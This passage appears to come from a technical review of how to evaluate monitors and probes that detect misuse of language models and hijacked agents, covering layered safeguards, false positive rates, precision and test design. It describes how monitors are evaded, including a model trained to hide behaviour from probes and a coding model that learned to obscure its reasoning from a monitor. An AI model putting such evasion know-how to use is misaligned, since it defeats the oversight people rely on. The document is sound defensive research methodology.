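The class detectors that Yin and colleagues trained are one example from image research. When a search changed a picture without limit to raise the "dog" detector's score, the result looked like a dog. With many ordinary networks, the same kind of search produces patterns that mean nothing to people. An attacker will struggle to make a picture of a cat pass as a dog if it has to look like a dog to pass. Tramèr and colleagues saw these recognisable images as a good reason to believe the defence was robust.

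In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), researchers trained a language model to behave as if certain passages of text were invisible, then tried to hide this behaviour from monitors. Training the model to fool activation probes destroyed the behaviour and damaged the model's general abilities, and newly trained probes could still read the passages.

The study tested three ways of evading the monitors. None of them preserved the hidden behaviour, evaded the probes and restored normal attention patterns at the same time. These goals conflicted less in a second model, where attention looked normal and some of the hidden behaviour survived, but the probes still worked. The attackers changed the model's weights, so the results may not apply to attackers who can only choose prompts. A method the study didn't test might also succeed.

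A signal can accompany harmful requests without being necessary to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe that ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time, yet it blocked none of the prompts designed to evade it. Another probe, attached to an earlier layer, was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at recognising harm. It had apparently learned differences in style or subject, which an attacker could change while still making the same harmful request.

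Activation watermarking uses fine-tuning to try to link a keyed direction to harmful answers. The link is incomplete, since the model can still give some harmful answers with only a weak signal. Nothing in the training forces the model to use that direction when it works out a harmful answer.

Existing signals of this kind make evasion harder, often because a model that evades them is less useful to the attacker. To show that a signal prevents evasion, a developer would have to show that the model can't produce the harmful result in any other way.

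Developers should also be careful about training a model to lower its monitor's score, because this optimises the model against the monitor and may make the score uninformative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a coding model trained this way learned to obscure its written reasoning from a monitor.

### When do layered monitors fail independently?

Developers can also add monitors that read different evidence, such as the answer's text or the user's earlier requests. The benefit depends on whether the monitors miss the same attacks. For two monitors that see the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share of attacks that pass both as

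p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each monitor misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 10%. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only 1% of attacks pass both. If ρ is 0.6, the share is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. If ρ is 1, the second monitor adds nothing.

This correlation is hard to measure by attacking each monitor separately and recording which harmful requests get through, because the prompt that gets a request past one monitor usually differs from the prompt that gets it past another. The records can show that both monitors are vulnerable on the same topics even if each would have caught the prompts that evaded the other. They also don't measure how well the complete system would resist someone attacking all of it.

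Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two monitors appear to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated this effect by running the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. The two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They then tested all 21 pairs of seven safeguards, and no pair had a correlation clearly above 0.62. The safeguards didn't fail independently, but the experiment couldn't show that similarities between them were the cause.

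The complete system let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted, in every comparison precise enough to judge. It also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the predicted 60%. One text classifier provided most of the protection, cutting the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The other six safeguards had little or no effect on that attack. A different attack got past the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

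Monitors that use different evidence can have less correlated failures on attacks that weren't designed to evade both, as with the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined. Once attackers target all the monitors together, as He and colleagues did with three image detectors, independent failures on earlier attacks give little indication of how the combination will perform. A second monitor helps most when evading the first makes the second harder to evade, or when the attacker can't learn about the second.

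Monitors that each check only part of a conversation can also all miss an answer that looks harmless alone but is harmful given the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with its request. In 226,000 attempts against the new classifier, testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities. At the rate measured for the pair, they would have found about four, with about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The new classifier needed about 50% more compute.

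A user's history provides evidence that a single input doesn't contain. An attacker who can't compute gradients usually has to submit many slightly different versions of an image, and a monitor can look for this repetition. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a detector that caught six such attacks after an average of about three queries, even when the attackers varied their queries to avoid detection. None of the attacks succeeded, whereas informed attacks on two earlier detectors of the same type succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time.

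History monitors work well when the model is kept secret, because attackers then have to submit the queries that the monitor looks for. They don't provide this protection when an attacker can develop the whole attack on a copy of the model and submit it once. An attacker with many accounts may also be able to evade them by spreading the queries out, unless the monitor compares requests across users.

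## How should resistance to informed attackers be measured?

A monitor can seem strong because the people who tested it knew little about it or gave up early. Anyone judging a claim of resistance needs to know what the attacker knew and could do, what share of attacks the monitor caught at a fixed low false positive rate, whether those attacks would have worked, and how the results changed as the attacker tried harder.

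### The attacker and the attacker's aim

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a claim of resistance without one is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. For an image detector, the threat model includes the perturbation budget. For a language-model monitor, it might specify an attacker who knows the monitor's design but not its weights, learns which requests it blocks, and can send up to 1,000 requests from one account. Someone who gets past the monitor with 10,000 requests has learned something useful about it but hasn't disproved a claim of resistance to that attacker.

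The true positive rate can mislead if most of the attacks would have failed even without the monitor. Suppose researchers send 1,000 harmful requests to a language model, which refuses 900 and answers 100. If the monitor flags 890 of the refused requests and 10 of the answered ones, its true positive rate is 90%, but it catches only 10% of the attacks that worked. Researchers should therefore also report the share of attempts that both achieve the attacker's aim and pass the monitor, which here is 90 in 1,000.

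It can be hard to decide whether an attack on a language model worked. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. It therefore presents its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harm prevented.

Apparent evasions also need a check that the altered attacks still succeed. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) cut one detector's true positive rate from 77% to 3% by changing something attackers control, but they didn't run this check.

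Timing also matters when a task has several steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a test that credits a monitor only if it flags a conversation by the step at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. A flag on the first step earns full credit, so the test doesn't penalise flagging too early.

### How an average can hide failure

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a developer has to choose a single threshold.

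Suppose a detector gives every attack a score of 0.7. Of 100 harmless inputs, 92 score below 0.5 and 8 score above 0.9. The AUC is high, at 0.92, but to keep the false positive rate at 5% or less, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.9, where the detector catches no attacks. At a false positive rate of 8%, it would catch all of them.

Tehabsim and colleagues found almost this pattern in MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. With the language model Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of published attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. With Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. Researchers can reveal such jumps by reporting the true positive rate at several fixed false positive rates,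 such as the 1%, 5% and 10% used in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026).

Other detectors had the same problem as MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internals, each on four models and twelve families of attack. At the 1% setting, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the average AUC reached 0.96. None of the attackers had tried to evade these detectors.

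An average over attack families can also hide one that the monitor misses. When the researchers added examples resembling the missed attacks to MTK's stored set, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change cut the average for the other families from 47% to 10%. Reporting results for each family would show both the gain and the losses.

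A random seed that is favorable, whether by luck or selection, can improve a published result. MTK's released settings include a seed that determines, among other things, which examples MTK stores. Among 50 seeds, the default gave the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but they recommend testing several random selections of stored examples.

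A false positive rate measured on one set of prompts may not hold for the traffic a monitor receives in use. The researchers set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Developers should set thresholds on traffic like their own and report the false positive rate on new traffic.

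### When almost every message is harmless

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 90% raises about 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 111 harmless messages for every harmful one. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million while the true positive rate stayed at 90%.

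The general formula is

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%.

Many published test sets are closer to that second case. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, AI agents that have started following instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email. Attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and only one evaluation included informed attackers. A detector in their own experiments, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

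Precision also depends on which harmless inputs the monitor receives. At the same attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

How much low precision matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only sends a message to a stronger classifier, 10,000 false alarms among 10 million messages add little to the computing cost. But the same monitor could lock out thousands of innocent users every day if each alarm closed an account.

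### When attackers can try again

Suppose a monitor catches each attempt with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of 20 attempts is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so an attacker who can make 20 attempts without penalty has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. If the first flag closes the account, the attacker has to succeed on the first attempt, and the chance falls to 10%. Closing accounts helps this much only if new ones are hard to get, because an attacker with 20 accounts is back to 88%.

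These figures assume that every attempt that passes the monitor also achieves the attacker's aim. If only half do, the probability of success is 64% with 20 attempts and no penalty for flags, and about 5% when the first flag closes the account. A claim about repeated attacks should therefore include the number of attempts allowed, what happens after a flag, and how often an unflagged attempt works.

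The 88% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are often related. If a monitor always gives the same input the same score, sending one flagged message 20 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each flag may do much better than 88%. Without any assumption about how the attempts are related, the probability that at least one of the 20 passes could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

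Attempts are no longer independent once an attacker can reuse a successful input. If a monitor catches 90% of new inputs, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to find one that passes. If the attacker then sends that input another 999 times and it passes every time, the monitor has flagged only 9 of 1,009 attempts. The attacker can also share the input with other people. Closing accounts after a flag doesn't help at this stage because the input doesn't trigger one. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer discovers the successful input and blocks it, along with close variants.

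### Designing the test for the defence

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a monitor fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for failures may find one much sooner, so researchers have to search too.

Attacks that beat earlier defences are a useful starting point, but surviving them proves little, because their designers adapted them to those other defences. Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating such results as a sanity check and concentrating on attacks designed for the defence being tested. They don't think software can automate this work. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, has been run on four of the image defences they studied. It only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks defeated completely.

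Results against attackers who don't know about the monitor deserve even less weight. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even against them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that the two regretted not making this explicit and discouraged other researchers from citing their paper to justify such tests.

Tramèr and colleagues also advise testers to start with the simplest attack that could work and add parts only when it fails. A tester can usually find out why a simple attack failed, but when an attack has four competing terms, the cause could be any of the terms, their weights or a coding mistake. The attack should normally cover the whole system, including any step that processes the input before it reaches the model. But when a defence has many parts, it may be easier to find the one or two that matter and attack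 only those.

The objective should also be one where a better value always means a more successful attack. Suppose a system flags an image if either of two scores exceeds 1, and the attacker minimises their sum. An image with scores of 0 and 1.5 has a sum of 1.5, while one with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 has a sum of 1.8. Minimising the sum therefore selects the first image, which the system flags, over the second, which passes. Minimising the larger of the two scores fixes this.

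Testers should try several kinds of attack and count an input as vulnerable if any of them works. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of images, but on different ones, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80%. Reporting only the better attack's success rate would understate the risk by half.

A single success rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots success against the perturbation budget in one curve and against the number of search steps or queries in another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also favours curves over single-budget results, and criticises comparisons that give attacks unequal amounts of computation. Text has no natural perturbation budget, so the horizontal axis could be the number of attempts, hours of expert work or money spent. If success is still rising at the end of the curve, the testers stopped too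 early to estimate the worst case.

### Signs that a test was too weak

Some results suggest that the search failed, whatever the strength of the monitor:

- The results show any of the signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues list, such as a success rate that doesn't rise with a larger budget.
- An informed attack does little better than a fixed one. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this in a defence that blends each image with others, and a corrected attack brought its accuracy down to almost that of the undefended model.
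- Doubling the number of search steps still raises success, which means that the search hadn't finished.
- Two attacks that normally perform alike give very different results. One such gap, 8.5% against 32%, led Tramèr and colleagues to the coding problem in the original attack on the detector that checks both stability under noise and closeness to a decision boundary.
- The testers never showed that their attack works on anything. They should also run it on an undefended model and on a deliberately weak defence, where it ought to succeed.
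- The designers tested a monitor only with the attack they had used to train it.

A test can show none of these signs and still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that completely ineffective defences could satisfy its whole checklist, while some of the strongest known defences don't. For image detectors, Tramèr's plausibility check can catch some implausibly strong claims. Publishing the monitor and its code also helps, because outsiders can then attack the exact system the developers tested.

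### When the same input gets different verdicts

Even without an attacker, a probe can give the same prompt different verdicts on different runs, because rounding varies slightly with the number format and the batch size (how many requests the computer processes together). Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect with 768 probes on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

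Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read only the prompt, and 2.8% changed when they read the twentieth token of the model's answer. Most of that increase came from differences in the generated text. Rounding sometimes changes which of two nearly equally likely next tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs. At token 20, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

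The effect of changing the batch size depended on the number format. With a common 16-bit format, a quarter of the answers had diverged by token 20. With a 32-bit format, no tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

Average accuracy hid most of this instability because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. At token 20, accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points while 2.8% of verdicts changed. Khatri recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree between runs, along with the batch size and number format.

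These effects are small compared with those of a deliberate attack, but they matter near the threshold, where an input that barely passes in one run may be flagged in the next. Testers should therefore repeat an apparent evasion before counting it. The experiments used fairly easy tasks, detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to these effects, since they work on harder inputs at low false positive rates.

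### From a good score to a valid alarm for agents

An agent may act many times during one task, and each action gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate per action and its errors are independent, a harmless task with ten actions triggers at least one alarm 40% of the time. This rate would be 5% if the errors always occurred together and 50% if they never did. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms per task, or per whatever unit an alarm interrupts.

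Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Gao ran an agent ten times on each case and used the probes to predict, just after the agent had read the planted instructions, whether it would carry them out. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 over individual runs. But at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once. The probe Gao had chosen in advance as the main one caught two.

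The thresholds also didn't carry over well to new cases. The main probe's threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate but produced false alarms in 19% of the test cases, probably because those cases differed from the ones used to set it. The study tested one small agent on one benchmark, with slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned, and nobody tried to evade the probes.

Probes did better on two other tasks. In a test of recognising high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the true positive rate from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. Gao concludes that activations can improve detection, but that a good AUC isn't enough to justify an alarm.

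Developers also need enough harmless cases to set a threshold. Suppose they use the highest score among 59 independent harmless cases (ten runs of the same task don't count as ten independent cases). If that threshold would flag more than 5% of new harmless cases, all 59 must have scored in the lowest 95% of harmless cases, which happens less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%). They can therefore be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. With fewer than 59 cases, they can't reach that confidence even if none triggers an alarm. By the same calculation, a false positive rate of 1% requires 299 independent harmless cases, and the 0.1% in the example of 10 million messages requires 2,995.
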